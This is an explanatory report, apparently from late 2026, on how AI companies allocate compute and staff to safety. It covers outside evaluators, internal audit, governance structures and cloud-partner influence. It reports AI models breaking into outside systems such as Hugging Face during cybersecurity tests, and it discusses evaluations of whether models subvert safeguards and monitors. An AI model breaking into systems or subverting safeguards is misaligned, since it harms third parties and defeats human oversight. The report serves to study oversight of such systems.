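In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, a few days after Coxon's departure. Altman endorsed the idea the same day. Both chief executives promised to give outside evaluators a place inside their companies.

The similar titles suggest that the letter had some influence, but too much else happened that summer to isolate its effect. thezvi credits Coxon with the tipping point in a "preference cascade", in which people who had kept a view to themselves voice it once others do. The Hugging Face breach had also made the danger easier to believe. A chief executive who already favoured a slower pace may have welcomed a letter showing support from staff, including competitors' staff.

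Employees who sign a collective letter instead of resigning keep their jobs, their access to models and their compute, and a company can't easily dismiss many of them at once. However, a letter that many people can sign tends to be general. Signatories can ask for a slower pace, but they can't easily reveal that a particular model failed a particular test without breaking confidentiality.

Departing employees can be more specific, and one earlier disclosure led to a policy change. Until 2024 OpenAI required people who left to promise never to criticise it if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned, which was often most of their pay. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and told a journalist. The company then dropped the requirement, which made it safer for later staff to speak. That requirement was a written rule, hard to defend and quick to abolish. A company can't abolish a culture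 of haste in the same way, so Robinson's essay could persuade many colleagues and still change little about the next launch.

Because Robinson resigned, he will not write the next system card, and his successor may be less willing to include bad news. Public warnings probably work best when someone still at the company can act on them, as Achiam could after the essay appeared.

### Evaluators inside the company

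Under the September pledges, the evaluators would have the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and considers the choice of partners excellent.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, whereas METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI's offices to examine the Hugging Face breach. Apollo's team will assess four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not reward them for subverting safeguards, that they don't subvert safeguards even in demanding tests, that they have not tried to do so during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt. OpenAI will provide models at various stages of training, relevant data, monitoring records, conversations with researchers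 and compute for independent tests. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings during training.

The evaluators can publish their conclusions, but OpenAI may remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It may not remove information merely because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something from an employee, it can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers that the company refused, even if the information itself stays secret.

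thezvi argues that this falls short of Altman's promise, because the evaluators get selected material for agreed questions and lack an employee's general access. Former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable. An employee can come across a problem nobody thought to ask about, and a visitor with a list of approved materials is less likely to. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that it and five other companies signed in late September, and doesn't mention the earlier pledge.

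None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a release. Evaluators have influence because they might report unfavourably, but a report that appears after launch can only affect the next model. Evaluators could also help the company's own safety team when executives have discounted its warnings, since the same conclusion is harder to ignore when an independent group reaches it too.

### An internal audit function

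Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, proposes a more permanent arrangement in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). Banks and other large companies already employ internal auditors, who check whether the company's risk management works. These auditors report to the board of directors and are independent of senior management.

Schuett uses a standard framework with three lines of responsibility. At a frontier developer, the teams that build and release a model would have first responsibility for managing its risks. Safety and risk specialists would support and challenge those teams. Auditors would check both groups and report their findings to the board. They might check whether the testers of GPT-6.1 Astra had enough time and compute, whether the Safety Advisory Group saw every unfavourable result, and how often the chief executive overruled the group, but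 they would not decide whether the model was safe enough.

OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision, but much of what it knows comes from the executives who made it. Auditors would give the board a second source of information. Schuett also suggests auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers, so a researcher who feared dismissal could go to someone outside the normal chain of command.

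He acknowledges that auditors slow work down, that senior managers may win them over, and that their usefulness depends on their ability to recognise bad practice. The last limit is serious because, according to Robinson, nobody yet knows how to make advanced models reliably safe. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedure without being able to tell whether the procedure is any good. The board must also be willing to act on an audit report, since the report doesn't oblige it to.

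## Do safety failures bring safety teams more compute and staff?

OpenAI and Anthropic both moved people or compute towards safety after their models broke into outside systems in July 2026. Much of what they described went to security and monitoring, and neither appears to have published how much went to safety research. The August moves are the easiest to link to the break-ins. Anthropic announced further transfers and a training delay on 30 November, but said that no incident had caused the delay. Google and Meta had similar break-ins but don't appear to have announced comparable transfers.

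### The July incidents

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations, which the company declined to name. Anthropic staff found these cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Both companies' models were taking cybersecurity tests when they reached these outside systems.

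The quickest fixes for such failures are better-sealed test environments and monitors that can stop an agent while it works. Research into why a model oversteps its limits takes longer and would not have made the next test safe. Security engineers were therefore likely to get more resources before alignment or interpretability researchers did.

### OpenAI's pauses and the 5 to 10 percent

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement-learning training on models it intended to release, while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold, then restarted it on 28 August.

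A pause frees chips, but the company still has to decide who gets them. Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, told MIT Technology Review that the company had shifted 5 to 10 percent of compute from training new models to safety. It is unclear which compute the percentage refers to. Suppose OpenAI has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for research, including 20 for training new models. The shift would be 5 to 10 units if Chen meant a percentage of all compute, 2.5 to 5 if he meant research compute, and 1 to 2 if he meant the compute used to train new models.

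If Chen meant OpenAI's total compute, the shift alone was larger than the 1 to 2 percent that the Superalignment team reportedly received. But "safety" is a broad word here, and much of the compute may have gone to monitoring. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to compute use. If the monitored jobs took between a quarter and half of OpenAI's compute, the monitors would use 5 to 10 percent of the total, which would account for the entire shift Chen described.

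How long the shift lasts also depends on what the compute was used for. Monitoring uses compute continuously, whereas safety researchers who borrowed chips during a pause may have had to return them when training resumed.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a matching transfer of staff. By 19 August it had lost several senior people, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in the same article that more researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, the company slowed down partly to keep its staff, much as with the 2023 compute pledge.

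### Anthropic's transfers in August

Constantin reported that, in mid-August, Anthropic saw no need to pause. About two weeks later, the company disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) writes that the pause followed two incidents reported in late July, including one in a test that the UK's AI Security Institute ran. In mid-August, the company may have meant that it saw no need for a broader pause. Either way, outsiders learned about the pause only when Anthropic chose to tell them.

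Anthropic also moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and its product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Researchers who had worked on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, took on safeguards and security work. The company had about 5,300 employees in the autumn, according to The Week's *Anthropic*, so the 150 engineers were just under 3 percent of its staff.

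Security teams protect systems from intruders and, at an AI company, also keep models contained. Reliability teams keep the service running, and privacy teams protect customers' data. None of this is safety research, though an engineer who seals a test environment may prevent another break-in. The pretraining researchers' work was closer to safety research, since building safeguards is part of a safety team's job, but the reported figure of 150 covers only the product engineers.

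Each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria", which suggests that Anthropic lent these people for a limited task. A safety team can't plan years of research around borrowed engineers, though it can use them for short projects such as building a monitor.

### The announcements of 30 November

Eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also wrote that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is mainly meant to protect the model's weights (its parameters) from theft and to improve its alignment, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei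 will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, most of them from the reinforcement-learning, pretraining and inference teams. More than 100 others, about 2 percent of the staff, were to follow, including some senior technical leaders. The figures don't show how many went to alignment and how many to security. The "dozens" may also include the pretraining researchers reassigned in August, so adding the announcements together could count some people twice.

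These figures cover only staff, who also need compute. If a safety group of 200 gains 100 people but no compute, compute per person falls by a third. The new staff could still help the group get more compute. Senior people from capability teams know how to run large jobs and probably know who allocates the hardware, so they could become the kind of patron that ethics staff in the interview studies looked for.

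It is unclear who got the chips that the delay freed. At its early 2026 rate, Anthropic spends about $2 billion on compute every six weeks. If the postponed training would have used a tenth of that, the delay freed about $200 million of chip time. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and that Amodei expects them to make up for part of the lost time, so at least some of the freed hardware probably went to capability research.

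Anthropic estimated that 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week in mid-July, before these staff transfers. Repeating the measurement with the same rules would help show whether compute was also reallocated along with the staff.

Anthropic also gives safety researchers earlier use of some new models, an advantage that the staff numbers don't show. The company now waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained model that advances the frontier help with research on future models, but it exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Capability researchers must use an older model during that time. If such a model appeared every three months, safety staff would have this advantage about 15 percent of the time, provided they had enough compute to run it.

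Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Launches now depend on the safeguards staff's progress, so the staff can cite lost sales when they ask for chips. The pause is less helpful to researchers who study how models work. Anthropic's new restricted computing clusters, which make weights harder to steal, could even slow those researchers down if getting access takes longer.

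Amodei presents the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a joint statement. UA.News reports that they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Such limits wouldn't by themselves give OpenAI's safety teams more compute or staff.

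### Did the failures cause the moves?

The timing at OpenAI and Anthropic supports the idea that safety failures brought their safety teams more compute and staff. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that within a fortnight in June, both companies called for a slowdown in frontier development, released new flagship models and filed for stock market listings. At that point, neither appears to have announced a transfer like those of August, but both did so within weeks of the break-ins. The work they described, sealing test environments and monitoring agents, matched what had gone wrong.

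But a failure doesn't seem to be enough to bring a safety team more compute and staff. KTVU lists a break-in by Meta's Muse model, disclosed on 5 August, and three by Google's Gemini, which happened in May and became public in September after The Wall Street Journal made inquiries. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google and Meta may have strengthened their safety teams without announcing it. If they didn't, companies probably respond differently because of their leaders and staff, or because of how much attention each incident got.

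Pressure from governments may have contributed. Axios reports that in August OpenAI and Anthropic both faced a voluntary federal review whose details were not public. The White House Accord followed in late September, too late to explain the August moves. Amodei's November proposals go further than the accord, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, so the accord alone doesn't explain them either. Amodei is also trying to pressure the government himself. He says Anthropic's voluntary steps demonstrate its belief in the principles he wants in law. A company that asks for mandatory testing is more convincing if it has already given something up.

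Preparing for a stock market listing could lead a company to give its safety teams more compute and staff, or less. A break-in can frighten investors and business customers, who also care about reliability and privacy, the other two areas to which Anthropic assigned product engineers. But investors also want growth. thezvi reads Anthropic's October registration statement as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and as treating a slower pace as something the whole industry must adopt together. The business plan in the statement depends on using AI to build better AI faster than rivals do.

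Five weeks after that filing, Anthropic announced a delay of its own, lasting six weeks. Its shares rose 15.9 percent that day, WPXI reports. Other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster. That could make the next delay easier to defend inside the company. OpenAI may soon face similar pressures. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* reports that it was preparing for a possible listing by 2027.

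The companies' leaders emphasise what they expect from future models. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer and that work on preventing harm needed time to keep up. Six days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), described in *An Alien Mind* the prospect of machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". He argued that no developer should keep scaling at maximum speed, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). The same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

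These forecasts are hard to separate from the break-ins, which gave the companies evidence of what their models would do with more ability and less supervision. The incidents best explain the August transfers, which were for repair work and followed within weeks. In the case of the November delay, Amodei denies that there was even "a credible concern" that an incident had occurred. If he is right, a safety team can gain staff because executives expect trouble, and a public failure may only make it easier for them to act on that expectation.

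### Commercial motives and commercial costs

Some critics think the announcements mainly serve Anthropic's business. The conservative commentary site Hot Air argues in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) that Amodei wants regulation that would rely on evaluators and institutions with financial or personal ties to the company. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that rules for frontier developers let the established ones write the terms and keep newcomers out. Amodei would exempt smaller companies from the law, but a start-up would lose that protection once it grew into a serious competitor, which is when Le Pogam expects the rules to hurt it.

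These objections are about the proposed law. Anthropic could have selfish reasons for supporting it and still move 100 capable people to safety. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raises a more direct doubt, suggesting that Anthropic may have finished pretraining some models and been about to use its compute for later training stages anyway, which would make the "delay" part of the normal cycle. The company could answer this by showing an outside evaluator its training schedule from before the decision. Another commenter thinks a sham pause would be risky because an employee would probably expose it.

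Anthropic responds to charges of self-interest by saying that caution has cost it money. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and Scripps News quotes his phrase "costly delays". He doesn't appear to have put a dollar figure on the delays, but he points out that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

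The loss is smaller if rivals slow down too. A third commenter on the same post estimates that OpenAI's own safety problems forced it to slow down by about as much in the autumn. If so, Anthropic lost little ground to OpenAI, though it may have lost some to Google. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, on his blog thezvi, that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that sets it back in the near term and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances dictate what it does in ways outsiders can't easily see.

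Amodei also describes a partly offsetting benefit. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Those companies then tend to become more interested in it. This helps safety researchers if competitors actually transfer staff to safety and don't only announce that they will. But a company that recruits on its reputation for caution has much more reason to publicise staff moving to safety than to report them moving back.

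## How do investors and cloud partners affect what safety teams get?

Anthropic's outside investors have little say in how it divides its chips, because its seven co-founders control most shareholder votes and an independent trust elects most of the board. Investors still matter through the money they provide and the shares that employees own. Cloud partners have a more direct effect because Anthropic owes them hundreds of billions of dollars over the coming years, most of it due whether or not it uses the chips, so it needs a lot of revenue from its hardware. There is little sign that partners check whether a model is safe. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint board to do so, but Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on the public before the board had reviewed it.

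### Who votes on what at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and its founders raised $81.3 billion by selling about 980 million of them at $83 each, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of stock privately. The shares closed at about $97 on the first day. That price valued Anthropic at roughly $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including stock options and similar rights, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

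Buyers of these shares own part of the company but cannot control it. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describe five classes of stock in the registration statement.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, employees | One per share; 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
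| F (a single share) | The seven co-founders, through a jointly owned company | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Two of those three are Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder has one vote. Together they own about 10 percent of Anthropic. Four of them could therefore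 outvote all other shareholders on a general matter while owning about 6 percent of the company.

This stops shareholders from forcing either cuts or increases in safety spending. The founders could defeat a proposal that Anthropic publish its safety budget even if every public investor supported it. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, which resisted similar pressure. Activist shareholders spent years raising children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the issue.

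For an Anthropic safety team, who the founders are probably matters more than the voting rules. The founders, who hold the controlling vote, include Tom Brown, the chief compute officer, and Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability research. Some of them are therefore already involved in allocating chips and doing safety research, and a team with a founder's support has a powerful backer.

The founders' control can end if fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 consecutive days. That would start a 450-day transition, after which the Class F and Class E shares would disappear, according to International Business Times. The whole process would take about a year and a half, although L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) puts it at about three years. The directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*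 explains, so a majority of shareholders couldn't replace the whole board at once.

### What the trust can do for safety staff

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees, cannot dismiss the chief executive or allocate compute itself. Its power comes from choosing a majority of the board, which can normally replace the chief executive. If a safety team could not get enough compute for its tests, the trustees would have to learn about the problem, then persuade the directors they had elected, or appoint new ones, to overrule management. This process is slow for resolving a dispute about next week's experiments and better suited to replacing leaders who have repeatedly neglected safety.

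The trustees also need to know enough about AI safety to recognise when it is being neglected. The current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the U.S. central bank, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. thezvi sees the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic's board has a separate safety and risk committee, whose members include Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan brings useful experience from an industry that has to test its products before selling them, but neither man is an AI researcher.

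Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi. Employees probably do so through Class E shares, which vote only on special matters. thezvi writes that an employee's number of Class E votes depends almost entirely on how much Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity. Safety researchers who made large pledges would therefore have some influence over the trust's future, but so would colleagues who build products. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said a large enough majority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Under the new arrangement, outside investors seem to have lost much of that power to founders and employees.

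That makes the trust a check on outside investors more than on the founders. Suppose its four directors dismissed Dario Amodei because he had released a model against the safety team's advice. If the other founders and enough employees sided with him, they could use their votes to weaken the trust. The dismissal would be more likely to stand if the founders were divided or the staff agreed with the trustees, so the safety team's standing among its colleagues would matter a good deal.

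Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how this differs from an ordinary corporation. He says Twitter's directors would have had to accept an offer so far above the company's estimated value even if they distrusted Musk, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

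Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation makes it easier for its directors to defend a costly safety decision, but doesn't require them to make one. If a company is listed, Delaware law lets shareholders with at least $2 million of its stock sue if directors fail to balance shareholders' interests with the public's, and some employees may own that much. But the law gives directors wide discretion and doesn't specify how much compute or money should go to safety. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy researcher at Cornell, told Boston 25 News that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes expensive.

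### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

In a draft IPO prospectus that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and told investors that it must divide limited funds between compute, expensive researchers and safety (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). It also said that the returns on safety investment are unclear, and it did not disclose how much it spends on safety research.

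Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, and the share sale was expected to bring it another $79.4 billion. A shortage of cash is therefore an unlikely reason to refuse a safety team's request. Suitable chips and experienced researchers are harder to get quickly. Anthropic orders computing capacity a year or more ahead, so new money from investors cannot give a safety team many more chips this month.

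Companies also write risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A shareholder who was warned that safety work might never pay off will find it harder to complain later that the company wasted money on it. The filing also warns that the company's control structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests. Investors who accepted these terms gave the leadership room to spend on safety, without getting a promise that it would.

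Investors ordered nearly seven times the number of shares available despite the warnings, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. This suggests that Anthropic could raise money without giving investors control, though buyers may have expected the company to grow and paid little attention to its safety plans.

Other statements in the draft show why a safety team may still feel pressure from investors. Anthropic said that customers' use of Claude, and so Anthropic's revenue, depends on new models, and it described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Delaying a launch for another round of tests therefore means delaying something that investors have been told to expect. OpenAI has also given its investors a reason to value launches. It told them that growth had accelerated after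 it launched GPT-6 Astra, according to a source cited by The Paypers.

Anthropic also told investors that building reliable and secure AI is a collective responsibility and that the market will reward it. If so, a safety team's work attracts customers as well as preventing harm. But the company gives no estimate of this benefit, so an executive considering a delay has only a general belief in it to weigh against the lost sales.

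The risk of a severe accident is a more obvious financial reason to invest in safety. Anthropic warned that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be so large that it could not get insurance, according to International Business Times. It would then have to bear the loss itself, which gives shareholders an interest in prevention. A lack of insurance would also remove a possible outside check, because insurers often inspect what they cover and charge more for poor precautions. A safety team could have used an insurer's demands to support its own requests.

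The filing gives one example of Anthropic giving up possible revenue. The company chose not to develop image and video generators "in order to direct our compute toward our research and safety priorities". But "research" includes training new models, and Anthropic doesn't say how much of the saved compute went to safety.

Anthropic does not publish its safety spending, so investors can't see whether it rises or falls. Publishing regular figures would make it harder for the company to cut that spending unnoticed. It might also lead analysts to ask why the company spends more on safety than a competitor does. The founders could ignore such questions in a vote, but if the questions lowered the share price, paying employees in stock would become more expensive.

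The listing also lets employees see what their shares are worth every day, including days when the company announces a delay. That could make some of them less willing to support one. But shares that are easy to sell also make it easier to leave, and a safety researcher who already has enough money can take a bigger risk in opposing a launch or resigning over it. The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day of trading, while most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest.

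### OpenAI and the weekend when investors had no vote

OpenAI has had a different structure since October 2025, when its nonprofit parent became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became a public benefit corporation. OpenAI said at the time that the foundation owned about 26 percent of the business and Microsoft about 27 percent, with employees and other investors holding the rest. New share sales since then will have changed those percentages.

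The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so Microsoft's larger stake did not give it control of the board. In this respect, the foundation resembles Anthropic's trust. Unlike the trust, it owns shares and has more money to give away when OpenAI's value rises. The foundation's board and the company's board had mostly the same members after the reorganisation, including Sam Altman, so few of the foundation's directors were independent of the company's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached safety conditions to the reorganisation.

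OpenAI reinstated Altman within five days of dismissing him in November 2023, which shows how investors can influence a company without having votes. The nonprofit board had no duty to increase profits and needed nobody's permission to dismiss him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that Microsoft, venture capital firms and OpenAI's own staff pressed for his return. Many of the staff held valuable equity, and the dismissal threatened a valuation of more than $80 billion.

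Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and its main supplier of compute. It publicly offered jobs to Altman and to colleagues who wanted to follow him, and it had the chips they would need to continue their work. If most of the staff had accepted, the board would have been in charge of a company with few employees. Microsoft's influence came less from its ownership than from giving the staff a credible alternative to staying at OpenAI.

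The dispute affected a safety team's budget, though the budget was not its subject. By most accounts, the Superalignment team's shortage of compute got worse after Ilya Sutskever, who had argued for the team's chips and voted to dismiss Altman, lost his influence. The directors' formal power over the chief executive had not protected Sutskever.

Anthropic's investors and customers spent that weekend asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it couldn't. The trust has a clearer role than OpenAI's board had, and Anthropic has several large suppliers instead of one. But Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, and its partners have chips and a reason to hire them. If thezvi is right that founders and employees can overrule the trust, employees may not need to make that threat.

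### How fixed payments change the cost of an experiment

Anthropic's spending commitments have grown quickly. thezvi put the compute commitments in the October filing at roughly $800 billion. By the amended filing of 2 November, the company had promised about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. About $69.8 billion of this is due within twelve months. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $16.96 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion.

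Anthropic's largest contracts run for years. The L.A. Times lists $114.5 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic will pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, an average of about $917 million a month. Anthropic also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, over terms that run into 2029. Those payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. The L.A. Times counts the SpaceXAI agreement as non-cancellable, but the Financial Times reports that it can be ended.

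In most of these contracts, Anthropic has to pay even if the chips are idle. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* adds that it must keep paying even if it abandons a lease. A hypothetical example shows how this affects safety research. Suppose an hour of chip time costs $2 to rent and brings in $5 when it serves customers. If Anthropic could always rent another hour to serve customers, a one-hour safety experiment would cost it $2. If it has a fixed number of chips and customers are waiting, the same experiment costs it $5 in lost sales. If some chips are idle, the experiment costs almost nothing, because Anthropic has already paid for them.

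Long contracts can therefore make an experiment more expensive or cheaper, depending on demand. In 2026, customers have wanted more than Anthropic could supply. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said that when capacity runs short, the company can limit usage, make new customers wait, or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive compute elsewhere.

Anthropic pays $3.1 billion a month for SpaceXAI capacity. If it used 6 percent of that capacity for safety research, that share would cost about $186 million a month, or $2.2 billion a year. This estimate is probably too high, because the 6 percent figure was a share of research compute only. At roughly 4 percent of all compute, safety research would use about $124 million worth of the capacity a month.

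The lost sales could be several times larger than the cost of the chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $7 in revenue for every dollar of compute it used to serve paying customers. If it could sell extra capacity at the same rate, using $186 million of chips a month for safety would mean giving up about $1.3 billion a month in sales. The true loss is almost certainly lower, because additional customers might pay less, some chips are unsuitable for serving them, and extra sales bring other expenses. But an executive who sees even half that figure will need a good reason to approve the research. Capability experiments also use capacity that could be sold, but their supporters can promise a better product in return.

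Fixed payments cause a different problem when business is weak. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can stop spending at any time, the L.A. Times notes, and the five largest provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Some of Anthropic's own obligations run for ten years or more. A company with $100 in revenue might pay $70 for compute under fixed contracts and $25 for everything else, including staff. If revenue falls to $85, the company is $10 short. It can't reduce the compute bill, so unless it has savings or can borrow, it has to cut its other expenses by 40 percent. Its safety team might then lose researchers even though it has plenty of idle chips to use.

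Anthropic is not close to that point. Its cash and the proceeds of the share sale came to about $211 billion, enough to cover the next twelve months' commitments three times over without any revenue. But it had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. The remaining $826 billion of commitments would average about $92 billion a year over nine years. The company needs to grow considerably to pay that comfortably, which gives it a reason to keep releasing better models.

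Anthropic also relies on its partners for sales. According to International Business Times, about 48 percent of its revenue came through cloud marketplaces run by companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also offer competing models. Anthropic warns investors that its business could suffer if suppliers cut its compute, raised prices or ended its access. No supplier is known to have used this power to influence a safety decision. But partners also lose sales when Anthropic delays a model, and Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion. Their shares carry almost no votes, so any influence would have to come through these business relationships.

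Alphabet both owns Google DeepMind and supplies its compute, so leaders can move chips from another part of the business to a safety team without signing a contract. They can also take the chips back just as easily.

### Do partners check whether a model is safe?

Microsoft and OpenAI created the best-known arrangement of this kind, a joint Deployment Safety Board. The board included representatives of both companies, and it had to review and approve their most capable models before either company released them. In principle, this gave OpenAI's safety staff a second chance to stop a model, because Microsoft could refuse approval even if OpenAI's executives wanted to release it.

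Microsoft went ahead without the board at least once. In late 2022, it tested an early version of GPT-4 with some Bing users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, described the episode to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed after the article appeared that it had. It said that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

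OpenAI's handling of the joint board also caused a dispute with its own directors. According to a 2025 Wall Street Journal account by Keach Hagey, Altman told them that the joint board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found approval for only one feature. Many of the account's sources had taken sides in the dispute, but the account and Microsoft's admission about India together suggest that executives at both companies could treat the joint review as a formality.

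A partner also has a conflict of interest when it reviews a product it wants to sell. Microsoft was building GPT-4 into Bing while its representatives sat on the board that reviewed the model. Microsoft had good reason to avoid an embarrassing failure, but also to launch before Google could respond. A partner's review is most likely to help a safety team when the partner's reputation is at risk and it has no deadline of its own.

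Contracts could also include safety conditions directly. When Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement in October 2025, they announced that Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology until 2032, including models developed after artificial general intelligence (AGI) was achieved, "with appropriate safety guardrails". They also agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. The panel had a commercial purpose, since other rights in the agreement depended on its decision. The announcement did not define the guardrails or mention any right for OpenAI's safety staff to enforce them.

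The reported terms of Anthropic's cloud contracts cover capacity, prices and dates. They do not appear to make the supply of chips depend on a safety test, or to require Anthropic to use any of the capacity for safety research. A supplier has little reason to ask for such terms, because it gets the same fixed payment whether the chips run a product or a safety experiment.

That indifference might make cloud providers useful as checkers. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that providers could keep records of large AI workloads, verify some of what customers do and help enforce rules. Providers already measure usage for billing, and they can observe technical patterns without reading a customer's data. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging information, while serving customers typically takes smaller groups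 of chips whose load rises and falls with the number of requests.

A cloud provider could help confirm a pause in large-scale training, such as the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November. It would have much more trouble confirming what share of compute goes to safety research, because safety and capability research look much the same from outside.

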